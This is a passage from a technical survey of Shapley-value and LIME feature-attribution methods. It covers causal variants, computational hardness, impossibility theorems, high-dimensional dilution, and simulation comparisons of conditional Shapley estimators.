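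They tested this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with scores averaged over many people. Under the marginal rule, marital status had a much larger score than family relationship. The two features are so closely correlated that the conditional rule gave them equal scores. Frye and colleagues then required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features. Sex, which had a small score under the conditional rule, now had the largest. Its influence on income passes partly through marital status, occupation and working hours, and the causal order assigns that influence to sex. The network was the same throughout, so the change in ranking came entirely from the change in scoring rule.

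Without symmetry, the user can change the result considerably by choosing the order in which features are added. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three features that are all 1 in the case being explained and almost always 0 otherwise. Shapley values give each feature a third of the credit, while a single fixed order gives almost all of it to the feature added last. They use the example to correct Lundberg and Lee, who had claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Using a fixed order also satisfies all three, so symmetry is needed as well.

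Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep symmetry and change the value function to

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

This has the same form as the expression that Janzing and colleagues use, but here the intervention changes the real-world feature rather than the program's input. Setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, whereas entering "winter" into a program leaves the temperature field unchanged. Causal Shapley values therefore include a feature's indirect effects on the output through other features, while marginal values include only direct effects.

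Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model that has two features but uses only one. They consider four causal structures that all produce the same data. With a correlation of 0.9, a weight of 1 and both features equal to 1, the two features' scores sum to 1. Their formulas give the unused feature the following scores.

| Causal story | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
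| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unused feature causes the used one | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Used feature causes the unused one | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the two causal columns distinguish a hidden factor from features that influence each other. If a hidden factor causes both features, changing the unused one does not affect the other, so Heskes and colleagues regard a score of 0.45 as an error. They also criticise the marginal column. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature. The marginal explanation is the same for a 13-degree day in autumn and a 13-degree day in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter.

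Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they depend on the order the user declares for the features, even if the causal link between them has a strength of zero. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1/4. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, respectively, but leaves the other kinds of Shapley value unchanged.

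Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, argue that all these methods go wrong by crediting whole features. Their method, DAG-SHAP, credits the arrows of a causal graph, so that a feature's direct effect and its effect through another feature enter the calculation separately. They object that asymmetric values always add a cause before its effects, so the cause never gets credit for its interactions with them. Symmetric causal values, they argue, include orders that set an effect to its observed value before adding its cause, even though the effect may have had that value only because of the cause.

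Sun and colleagues claim that DAG-SHAP is the only method that meets four requirements. Scores must add up to the output's difference from a baseline, and they must reflect causal effects rather than correlations. A feature must also get credit for its joint contribution with the features it affects, and it must get credit only for the part of its influence that does not come from other features. The claim will persuade readers who accept these requirements. The method also needs a complete causal graph of the features, without loops, whereas asymmetric values can work with a partial order.

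For large networks, the main obstacle is knowing the causal graph. Frye and colleagues say that the full causal model is very rarely known in machine learning, because datasets often have hundreds or thousands of features. With images, even a correct graph might not help. Neighbouring pixels are similar because the same object produced them, and changing one pixel does not change the next. This is the hidden-factor case from the table, extended to thousands of features. In this case, causal Shapley values equal marginal ones, so they again rely on unrealistic mixed inputs.

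## What the mathematics says about many features and flexible models

LIME and SHAP have trouble with large networks even when the input features are independent. The number of feature coalitions soon becomes too large to enumerate, LIME's altered copies all lie at about the same distance from the input, and individual scores can shrink below the sampling error. Grouping the features eases all three problems. A fourth problem remains even when every score is exact. Two models can have identical scores at an input but respond in opposite ways when that input changes.

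### Counting coalitions

With 20 features, a computer can still run a small model on all of the roughly one million coalitions. If an image network divides a picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and each patch is one feature, there are 2^196 coalitions, or about 10^59. At a trillion model runs per second, computing the full Shapley formula would take about 10^47 seconds, compared with less than 10^18 seconds since the universe began.

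Permutation sampling avoids the enumeration. The software puts the features in a random order, switches them from absent to present one at a time, and records the change in the output each time. Averaging the changes for each feature over many orders gives an estimate of its Shapley value. With 10,000 features, 1,000 orders and 100 background rows to fill in the absent features, explaining one input takes a billion model runs (10,000 × 1,000 × 100). A network that processes 10,000 inputs a second would need about 28 hours.

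KernelSHAP can use fewer runs, but its regression has one unknown per feature. With 2,000 coalitions and 10,000 features, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the sampled outputs equally well. LIME's default of 5,000 copies is also too few for 10,000 features, so its penalty or feature-selection step determines which of the possible answers the user sees.

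### When exact scores are feasible

SHAP scores can be easy to compute even when there are many coalitions. In a linear model with independent features, each score is a coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, however many features there are. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) identifies which other models allow a shortcut. It proves that, with independent features, computing the SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, apart from a polynomial factor (a fixed power of the problem's size).

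One direction of the proof is immediate. The scores add up to the output minus the average output, so anyone who has the scores can find the average. For the other direction, take n binary features that all equal 1 in the input being explained, and write v_k for the sum of v(S) over all coalitions of size k. Now change each feature's probability of being 1 from p_j to (p_j + z)/(1 + z), where z is some positive number. If E_z is the average output under the new probabilities, then

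v_0 + v_1 z + v_2 z² + … + v_n zⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ E_z

Computing E_z for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which can be solved for all the sums v_k. Finding these sums twice, once with a feature set to 1 and once with it set to 0, is enough to score that feature, because the Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size. For one feature out of 100, this means computing 200 averages instead of comparing 2^99 pairs of coalitions.

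The shortcut helps only if the averages are easy to compute, as they are for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. For neural networks with sigmoid units, Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm does this in polynomial time, and most researchers believe none exists. The task is #P-hard even for logistic regression if the output is a probability. The log-odds of the same model are linear, so explaining them instead takes only one multiplication per feature.

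Dependence between features makes the conditional rule much harder to apply. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that just returns one of its features. Even under a naive Bayes distribution, in which one common cause accounts for all the dependence, deciding whether a conditional score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm). If the training data are used as the distribution, computing the conditional scores is #P-hard.

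The marginal rule relies on unrealistic mixed inputs, but it often takes less computation than the conditional rule. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that marginal scores take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and tree ensembles that predict a number, even if the features depend on each other through a chain of hidden states. Conditional scores for these models are intractable in the same setting.

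That advantage disappears for neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues found the problem intractable for several kinds of network, even when a single reference input supplies all the absent values. Tree ensembles that vote for a class are hard too. An algorithm in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) goes through every combination of one path per tree, so its running time grows like m^k for k trees with m leaves each. Twenty trees with ten leaves each have 10^20 combinations.

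These theorems concern the worst case, and some networks are easier. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a family of logical circuits that includes binary decision trees. One of the team, Leopoldo Bertossi, and another co-author later converted binary neural networks into such circuits and used the algorithm to score the networks' inputs.

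A user might also settle for approximate scores. For an output between 0 and 1, about 74,000 random draws estimate one feature's score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. An error of 0.01 hardly matters if the score is 0.3, but it is 100 times as large as a score of 0.0001. Arenas and colleagues studied a simple kind of model, a logical formula that returns 1 if every condition in at least one of several lists holds. They proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate the scores of all such formulas to within a small percentage of their true values, or even always determine which of two features has the higher score.

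### LIME's neighbourhood

LIME is supposed to explain a model's behaviour close to one input, so it needs altered copies of that input that stay close to it. With many features, random sampling produces almost none. Suppose LIME draws each of d features from a standard normal distribution, and the input x is a typical case from the same distribution. Each feature adds 2 on average to the squared distance between a copy and x, half from the scatter of the copies and half from x's distance from the mean. The squared distance therefore averages 2d, with a standard deviation of about √(6d).

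| Features | Average squared distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 7.7 | 39% |
| 100 | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 245 | 1.2% |

The effect on the weights depends on the kernel width. LIME's public software sets the width for tabular data to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. At that width, the weights of typical copies differ by only about 2% when d is 10,000, so near and far copies count almost equally in the regression. With a narrow fixed width of 1, by contrast, a copy whose squared distance is one standard deviation below average gets e^122 times the weight of an average copy, so a handful of copies determine the whole fit. Changing the width only reweights the copies already sampled, so it cannot make up for a lack of close ones.

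LIME's default software for tabular data measures distance by counting the features that fall in a different bin from x. Its kernel is almost flat however many features there are. At the default width, a perturbed copy that shares every bin with x gets only 2.4 times the weight of one that shares none. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for very wide kernels therefore approximates the result well. Each coefficient compares averages over copies scattered across the whole range of the data.

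Such a coefficient can have the wrong sign for x. Suppose that being in x's bin for feature a raises the output by 1 if feature b is also in x's bin, and lowers it by 1 otherwise. The effect at x is then +1. But with four bins per feature, only a quarter of the copies share x's bin for b, so an evenly weighted regression gives feature a the coefficient 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, demonstrated the loss of contrast on credit data. They trained gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, on 100 variables and explained a prediction with LIME. Many of the coefficients were small, and almost all the features appeared equally important. They attribute this to the kernel, which LIME applies before it selects features. The correct explanation is unknown, though, so the model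 may really have spread its weight over many variables. Visani and colleagues advise reducing the number of variables before training, which changes the model as well as the explanation.

### Small scores and repeated runs

If a prediction differs from the average output by 0.8 and SHAP divides that difference among 10,000 features, the average score is 0.00008. Suppose one feature's contribution varies from one random feature order to the next with a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging over 1,000 orders leaves a standard error of about 0.0003, about four times the average score. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average score would take about 1.6 million orders. With 100 background rows, that would require 1.6 trillion model runs.

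A chart of the top features makes the problem worse because it selects the largest estimates. If all 10,000 features had a true score of 0.00008 and independent errors of this size, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.0013, or 16 times the true score. A second run would almost certainly produce an entirely different top ten, since two random sets of ten features out of 10,000 share a feature only about 1% of the time.

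Checking that the scores add up will not reveal the errors. In permutation sampling, the steps in each order run from the empty coalition to the full one, so they always sum to the difference between the values of those two coalitions, and so do their averages. KernelSHAP imposes the same total as a constraint. Fixing the random seed gives identical scores every time, but they contain the same errors.

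Some scores can be large even when a model has many features. If ten features account for the whole 0.8, they average 0.08 each, far above the error in this example. Under the marginal rule, a feature that the model ignores never changes the output, so its estimate is exactly zero in every run. Positive and negative scores can also be large and mostly cancel out. For example, 5,000 features with scores of 0.01 and 5,000 with scores of −0.00984 add up to 0.8. Dilution is most severe when a network uses many features and each contributes a little in the same direction, as the pixels of a large object might.

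LIME's explanations vary between runs because each run draws new perturbed copies of the input. Visani and colleagues propose two indices to measure this variation, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index compares every pair of runs and averages the share of selected features they have in common. For each feature in the explanations, the Coefficients Stability Index computes a 95% confidence interval for the feature's coefficient in each run. It then calculates how often pairs of these intervals overlap and averages this rate over the features.

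They tested the indices on 56,311 Italian loan applications, about 3% of them from people who did not repay. This time they kept only 20 variables, because they expected LIME to fail with more. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, asking for seven features each time. Both indices were high with well-chosen settings, but a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty made the explanations inconsistent, even though the model and the applicant were the same.

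If LIME picked 7 of 20 features at random, the first index would still average 35. The second is higher when coefficients are very uncertain, because wide confidence intervals overlap easily. High values on both would show only that LIME's explanations are consistent, and Visani and colleagues acknowledge that a stable explanation may still describe the model poorly. They also discuss Zafar and Khan's fix, which uses real training cases instead of random copies. It gives the same answer every time, but it can approximate the model badly where training cases are sparse, which is nearly everywhere when there are thousands of features.

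SHAP's estimates can be poor even for small models. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values on classifiers simple enough to compute them. The two feature rankings almost never matched. The exact values treat all inputs as equally likely, while the software averages over background data, so sampling error may not explain the whole gap.

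### Models with equal scores and opposite behaviour

Even an exact SHAP score may not answer the user's question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that SHAP scores cannot reliably answer such questions for flexible models.

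Even with one feature, a SHAP score does not determine how the model responds to small changes in that feature. Let x = 1 and let the reference value be 0, so that the SHAP score is f(1) − f(0). The model f(x) = x has a score of 1, and its output rises with x. Another model rises from 0 to 1.2 as x goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Its score is also 1, but a small increase in x from there lowers the output. A third model could be very steep at x = 1 and still have a score of 0, because its output there equals its output at x = 0.

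The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy completeness, which is another name for the efficiency axiom, and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's derivatives along a straight line from a reference to the input. The theorem does not cover LIME because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the output.

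The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the background data must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Networks of moderate size with these units meet the second condition because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

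Suppose a user uses the score to tell rising models from falling ones. Any decision rule has a guaranteed success rate for rising models, which is its success rate on the rising model it identifies least often, and likewise for falling models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates add up to at most 1, a limit that a coin toss already reaches with a rate of one half on each. The same bound applies to distinguishing models that respond to a feature from models that ignore it.

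A guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard, so they also considered averages over a family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain background data, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs in a quarter to a half of these models. For example, if n = 2 and the background consists of √0.6 and −√0.6 in equal numbers, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time, the slope is positive but the score is negative.

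Neither result shows how trained networks behave, since training might not produce the awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and computed scores for 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range to find out which direction raised the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on either question. LIME and two methods based on derivatives could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

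The image result is less relevant to common practice than the tabular one, because each feature was a single pixel and users usually score patches. A defender of SHAP can also object that a score compares an input with the background and isn't meant to predict what happens if one feature changes slightly. Kumar and colleagues' curved model, where a score of +2 occurs at the maximum, shows the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that people do make such inferences, citing work on eligibility rules for clinical trials in which researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival in the trial.

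They recommend testing the model directly. Running it on 20 altered copies per feature, the number used in their tests, takes 200,000 runs for 10,000 features, far fewer than the billion in the permutation example. This works if the user can state the question precisely. It can miss interactions because it tests one feature at a time unless the user specifies a group. Changing one of several correlated features also still creates unrealistic inputs.

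### Features that could not have changed the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection, based on logic. They look for sets of features that guarantee a classifier's decision when their values are fixed and all other features can vary, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and that relevant ones can have a value of zero.

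One of their examples is a classifier with three binary features. It returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and {x₁, x₂} is the only minimal set of features whose values guarantee that output, so x₃ is irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and there are two minimal sets, {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. If all inputs are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are as follows:

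| Feature | Status at (1, 0, 1) | Shapley value | Status at (1, 1, 1) | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | relevant | −0.25 | relevant | 0 |
| x₂ | relevant | −0.375 | relevant | 0.375 |
| x₃ | irrelevant | 0.125 | relevant | 0.125 |

The features are independent here, so correlation plays no part. At (1, 0, 1), x₃ gets credit because the Shapley formula includes coalitions without x₁. The average for those coalitions includes inputs with x₁ = 0, where x₃ alone decides the output. At (1, 1, 1), adding x₁ raises the expected output if only x₂ is present and lowers it by the same amount if only x₃ is present, so the two effects cancel.

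Huang and Marques-Silva also report cases in which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen for Boolean functions with any number of variables. It does not show how common such functions are, and neither work shows how often the problem occurs in trained neural networks.

The strength of the objection depends on what the scores are used for. Learning only that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.75, and the Shapley value correctly includes this change. The dummy axiom does not require x₃ to score zero, because x₃ affects the classifier's output on other inputs. On this reading, Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. But someone who receives the decision for (1, 0, 1) and reads the scores as reasons for it will see x₃ listed, although changing x₃ could not have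 altered the decision while x₁ stayed at 1.

As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score that is based on all the minimal sets and is zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. They accept that finding all the sets would be difficult for complex models. They also argue that any redefinition of the Shapley value that respects relevance is unlikely to have an efficient algorithm, even for fairly simple logical circuits.

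### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A more recent theorem connects flexible models with correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, or strongly correlated. It starts from the Rashomon effect that Vidal and Ferry describe.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies mainly on x₁, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the correlated feature x₂. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between the runs, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong for one of them. Declaring a tie avoids both the change and the error, but leaves the ranking incomplete. The exact copies x₁ and x₂ discussed earlier are an extreme case.

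*The Attribution Impossibility* also estimates how unevenly credit can be split between correlated features. For gradient-boosted trees, it derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the attributions of two features with correlation ρ, which is 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. For the lasso, the ratio has no limit because the lasso can drop one of the features. A proof assistant, software that checks each logical step, has verified the theorems. The core impossibility requires only the Rashomon effect, but the wider results also rely on 16 axioms. The software cannot check whether those axioms describe real training.

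The proposed remedy is to explain an ensemble of models. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, but it is less useful to an auditor who has to explain the one model a hospital runs.

### Grouping features

The simplest way to reduce the problems caused by having many features is to score groups of features instead. With 25 groups in place of 10,000 features, the permutation example needs 2.5 million model runs instead of 1 billion. A total effect of 0.8 then averages 0.032 per group. For images, LIME groups pixels into superpixels, which SHAP can also use as players.

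Groups can also capture effects that individual scores misrepresent. Suppose a model multiplies ten features that all equal 1, and absent features are set to 0. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the additive explanation predicts an output of 0.9 when one feature is missing, but the true output is 0. If all ten features form one group, its score of 1 describes the model correctly, because the features can only be present or absent together.

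*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a general argument of this kind, with an impossibility theorem for scores of individual features. The theorem applies to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The paper contrasts this with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerns highly non-linear models, where a linear summary could be expected to fail. A further theorem shows that scores for groups can succeed where individual scores fail. The resulting method builds networks that learn groups during training and use them to explain predictions, so it cannot explain an existing network of another design.

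For an existing network, the user has to choose the groups. A large patch may contain both a tumour and healthy tissue, and its single score can't distinguish them. Small patches again require more computation and dilute the scores. The value of a group can also differ from the sum of its members' values, as the example with copied features showed, so two reasonable ways of dividing an image can produce different rankings. Greying out a whole patch also still creates an image unlike those in the training data.

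### Scoring latent features

Another way to reduce the number of players is to describe the input with latent features, such as an object's position or a person's age. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020) apply Shapley values to such features in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*. The user needs an encoder and a decoder, such as those of a VAE.

To evaluate a coalition, the software encodes x and a randomly chosen case x′. It takes the latent features in the coalition from x and the rest from x′, decodes the mixture, and runs the model on the result. The coalition's value is the model's average output over many choices of x′, and the usual Shapley formula converts these values into attributions. This is the marginal rule applied to latent features instead of pixels. A good decoder turns the mixture into a plausible image, whereas pasting pixels together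 would produce an obvious collage.

De Mijolla and colleagues checked the method on artificial images of simple shapes, with a classifier that counts white pixels in the top half. The latent features came from a VAE trained without labels. Vertical position and size received most of the credit, as they should, while shape, orientation and horizontal position received little. Scores for individual pixels could not have separated the effects of shape and size, because both depend on the same pixels.

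They also used the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. They sorted the 224 × 224 waves of each photograph into 25 frequency groups and estimated each group's score from 10,000 random samples. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny alterations designed to cause errors) relied mostly on coarse patterns, while ordinary networks were more sensitive to fine ones. For photographs of celebrities, they used a third kind of representation, in which they edited labelled attributes such as hair colour and age. Gender had the largest influence on a network that predicted whether people had rated a face "attractive".

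This approach relies on a second model, which may be wrong. Unless the decoder restores x perfectly, the scores explain the prediction for a reconstruction. If the network gives the original image a probability of 0.9 and the reconstruction 0.7, the scores account for the 0.7. The Fourier transform avoids this problem because it has an exact inverse, which a VAE lacks. The latent features may also fail to separate the concepts that people care about. On handwritten digits, de Mijolla and colleagues found one latent feature that mixed stroke thickness with the size of the hole in a digit, and they acknowledge that this can slightly corrupt the explanation. Latent features can also remain correlated. If age and hair colour go together in the data, the marginal rule will still combine them in unusual ways.

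### Faster estimators

Better sampling can reduce the error without changing the features. One method is to follow each random feature order with its reverse. If a model has no interactions among more than two features, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values for a fixed reference input. Each feature in an interacting pair gets the credit for the interaction in one of the two orders, so averaging them splits the credit equally. With 10,000 features, this takes about 20,000 model runs. Interactions among three or more features still leave some error.

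*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes two further lines of work. One improves KernelSHAP by using leverage scores, which measure how strongly a single data point can influence a regression, to choose the coalitions most informative for the fit. The other fits an auxiliary model to a sample of coalition values and computes Shapley values from that model. Trees make this practical because their exact Shapley values can be computed quickly, but those values are only as accurate as the fit unless the method also corrects for the auxiliary model's errors.

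A learned estimator does most of its computation during training, then reuses the result for many inputs. FastSHAP, for example, trains a second network on a version of KernelSHAP's regression loss, using many inputs and random coalitions. Once trained, the network returns all the scores for a new input in a single pass. This suits a hospital that explains thousands of scans a day, but the training is wasted effort for someone with one prediction to explain. The trained network always gives the same scores for the same input, so they don't vary randomly between runs, which makes systematic errors harder to notice. Checking for these errors on a new kind of scan requires the slow calculation that the estimator was meant to replace.

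## Simulations in which the right attribution is known

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a prediction on real data, so researchers who want to measure the error of LIME or SHAP have to simulate data. They choose the distribution of the features and the rule that produces the outcome, calculate the correct scores, and compare each method's scores with them.

Researchers must choose which scores to treat as correct. Some studies use the exact conditional Shapley values of a trained model, and others use the effects built into the data. KernelSHAP can compute marginal Shapley values perfectly and still match neither. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal values correct, so they would not count a mismatch with the conditional values as an error. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value underdetermined if a researcher reports it without its value function. Studies that report an attribution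 error should likewise state which scores they treated as correct.

### Three ways to fill in absent features

Aas and colleagues kept KernelSHAP's regression and changed only the step that fills in the absent features. They estimated the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, instead of taking values from random rows of the training data.

Their Gaussian estimator assumes that all the features together follow a multivariate normal distribution. If the kept features S have the values x_S, the absent features R then have the average

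μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ_S and μ_R are the overall means, Σ_SS contains the variances and covariances of the kept features, and Σ_RS contains the covariances between absent and kept features. With three standard normal features that all have correlations of 0.9, knowing that one equals 1 gives an expected value of 0.9 for the third, and knowing that two equal 1 raises it only to about 0.95. A similar formula gives the spread around the average. The software draws absent features from the resulting bell curve, runs the model on each draw and averages the outputs.

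The copula estimator allows for skewed features. It converts each feature to a standard normal scale according to its rank in the training data, applies the same formulas, and converts the draws back. Each feature can have any distribution, but the dependence between features must still be approximately Gaussian.

The empirical estimator avoids this assumption by finding training cases that resemble the input on the kept features and using their values for the absent ones. A case at distance D gets the weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where D accounts for the features' variances and correlations. When σ is small, the estimate relies on the closest few cases. A very large σ weights all cases equally, which gives the original KernelSHAP.

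The number of close training cases falls quickly as the number of kept features grows. With 2,000 training cases, independent standard normal features and an input at the mean, the expected number of cases within half a standard deviation of the input is about 766 on one feature, 112 on three features at once, and 0.35 on nine. Correlation slows this decline but does not prevent it. Aas and colleagues found that the empirical estimator worked very well when it had to match only a few features, but did worse than the Gaussian and copula estimators when it had to match more. They therefore also tried combinations that use the empirical estimator for coalitions of up to three features and one of the other two for larger coalitions.

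### Results with 3 and 10 features

In the 3-feature tests, Aas and colleagues paired each of three feature distributions with each of two kinds of model. The distributions were a Gaussian with equal correlations from 0 to 0.98, a skewed distribution with heavy tails, and a mixture of two Gaussians. The models were a linear regression and a set of gradient-boosted trees fitted to an outcome that changes in steps as each feature rises. For each test they drew ten batches, each with 2,000 training cases and 100 test cases, which gave 1,000 predictions to explain. They measured the mean absolute error between the estimated scores and the true conditional Shapley values. They used every coalition, so none of the error came from sampling coalitions.

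With the linear model and Gaussian features, the original KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every alternative beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The Gaussian estimator was generally the most accurate here, as expected, since the features were Gaussian. The empirical estimators were the most accurate on the two-cluster data. The alternatives also beat KernelSHAP on the stepped model. TreeSHAP, which is supposed to account for some dependence, was only slightly better than KernelSHAP on two of the three distributions and worse on the third.

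A threshold of 0.05 says little about the size of the error. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with standard normal features and equal correlations ρ, the exact conditional and marginal scores of a feature differ by

ρ(3 + 2ρ) / (3 + 3ρ) × (the feature's value − the average of the other two)

The average size of this gap is about 0.05 when ρ is 0.05, compared with a typical marginal score of about 0.8. It grows to 0.33 when ρ is near 0.65, then shrinks to 0.11 at 0.98 because the three values are nearly equal there. So for a linear model, stronger correlation does not always mean a larger error. A neural network's error might not shrink in the same way, since its outputs on mixed inputs need not be linear.

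The 10-feature tests used nine features that affect the outcome and one that does not. With Gaussian features the results resembled those for three. The last test combined skewed, heavy-tailed features with the stepped model:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original KernelSHAP | 1.182 | 0.000 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 | 0.014 |
| Copula | 0.526 | 0.504 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 | 0.633 |
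| Empirical | 0.307 | 0.737 |
| Empirical and copula | 0.236 | 0.791 |
| Empirical and Gaussian | 0.199 | 0.821 |

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a method's error to KernelSHAP's, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means no error. The published scores do not quite match the published errors (for example, the formula gives 0.68 for the Gaussian estimator), but the methods rank in the same order on both. The best combination removed about five sixths of KernelSHAP's error. Even the Gaussian estimator, whose assumption was false in this test, removed about two thirds.

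Aas and colleagues then applied the best combination to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts. Its scores were close to KernelSHAP's for features that were nearly independent of the rest, and very different for features correlated with many others. When they added up the scores within 12 groups of related features, the group that raised one customer's predicted risk the most according to the new method lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. Such disagreements matter in practice, but only the simulations provide a reason to prefer one method's answer.

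### Why the results do not extend to thousands of inputs

Aas and colleagues say that they could not run accurate tests in high dimensions. With d features, computing the exact scores for one prediction requires averaging over the absent features for each of the 2^d coalitions, and some of these averages are over d − 1 dimensions. We therefore can't infer from the errors they measured how wrong KernelSHAP is for a network with thousands of inputs, or whether its error per feature grows or shrinks as the number of features increases.

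The simulations also cannot show that the repairs would still work with many more features. With 10,000 features, the Gaussian estimator would need about 50 million variances and covariances. If these were estimated from 2,000 cases, Σ_SS would have no inverse for any coalition of 2,000 or more features, so the formula would fail without some further assumption. The empirical estimator would find no close cases for most coalitions. A generative network could fill in the absent features of an image, but nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the results could not be checked against it.

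*Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) slightly extends the earlier tests, using 21 Gaussian predictors with correlations between 0.2 and 0.3. Exact values are feasible in this setting because a linear model with Gaussian features has a simple formula for each coalition. The new approximations were about as accurate as an existing iterative method, which was much faster.

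In its larger simulations, *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) compares the estimated and true values of a sample of coalitions instead of computing exact scores. Its estimator, VAEAC, is a variational autoencoder that generates values for the missing features from the kept features and a list of which ones are missing. A single network can handle every coalition. Training it mostly on the sampled coalitions improved its accuracy significantly in high dimensions. But accurate coalition values are only an indirect sign of accurate scores, because errors in different coalitions can cancel or add up in the Shapley formula.

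### Regression and other estimators

An estimator can also avoid generating values for the absent features. A coalition's value is the model's average output given the kept features, which is also the prediction from those features with the least squared error. A regression that predicts the model's output from the kept features therefore estimates this value directly. With eight features, this takes 254 separate regressions, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones. Alternatively, a single "surrogate" regression can be trained on copies of the data with different features hidden.

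Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared these regressions with the estimators that generate absent features. They simulated 1,000 training cases and 250 test cases with eight Gaussian features, and set the correlation between neighbouring features to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. Assuming independence, as KernelSHAP does, was accurate at a correlation of 0 and often the worst choice at 0.9. Estimators that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. Among the others, VAEAC and a tree-based generator did best at low to moderate correlation, and separate flexible regressions did best at high correlation. When the features followed a skewed distribution instead, the estimator that assumed that distribution did best, VAEAC came second, and the Gaussian estimator no longer led.

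Modelling the dependence between features takes data. When Olsen and colleagues cut the training set to 100 cases, the method that assumes independence became more accurate relative to methods that model dependence. With 5,000 cases, it became relatively less accurate. Assuming independence could therefore give better estimates when a dataset has many features and few cases, even if conditional values are the goal.

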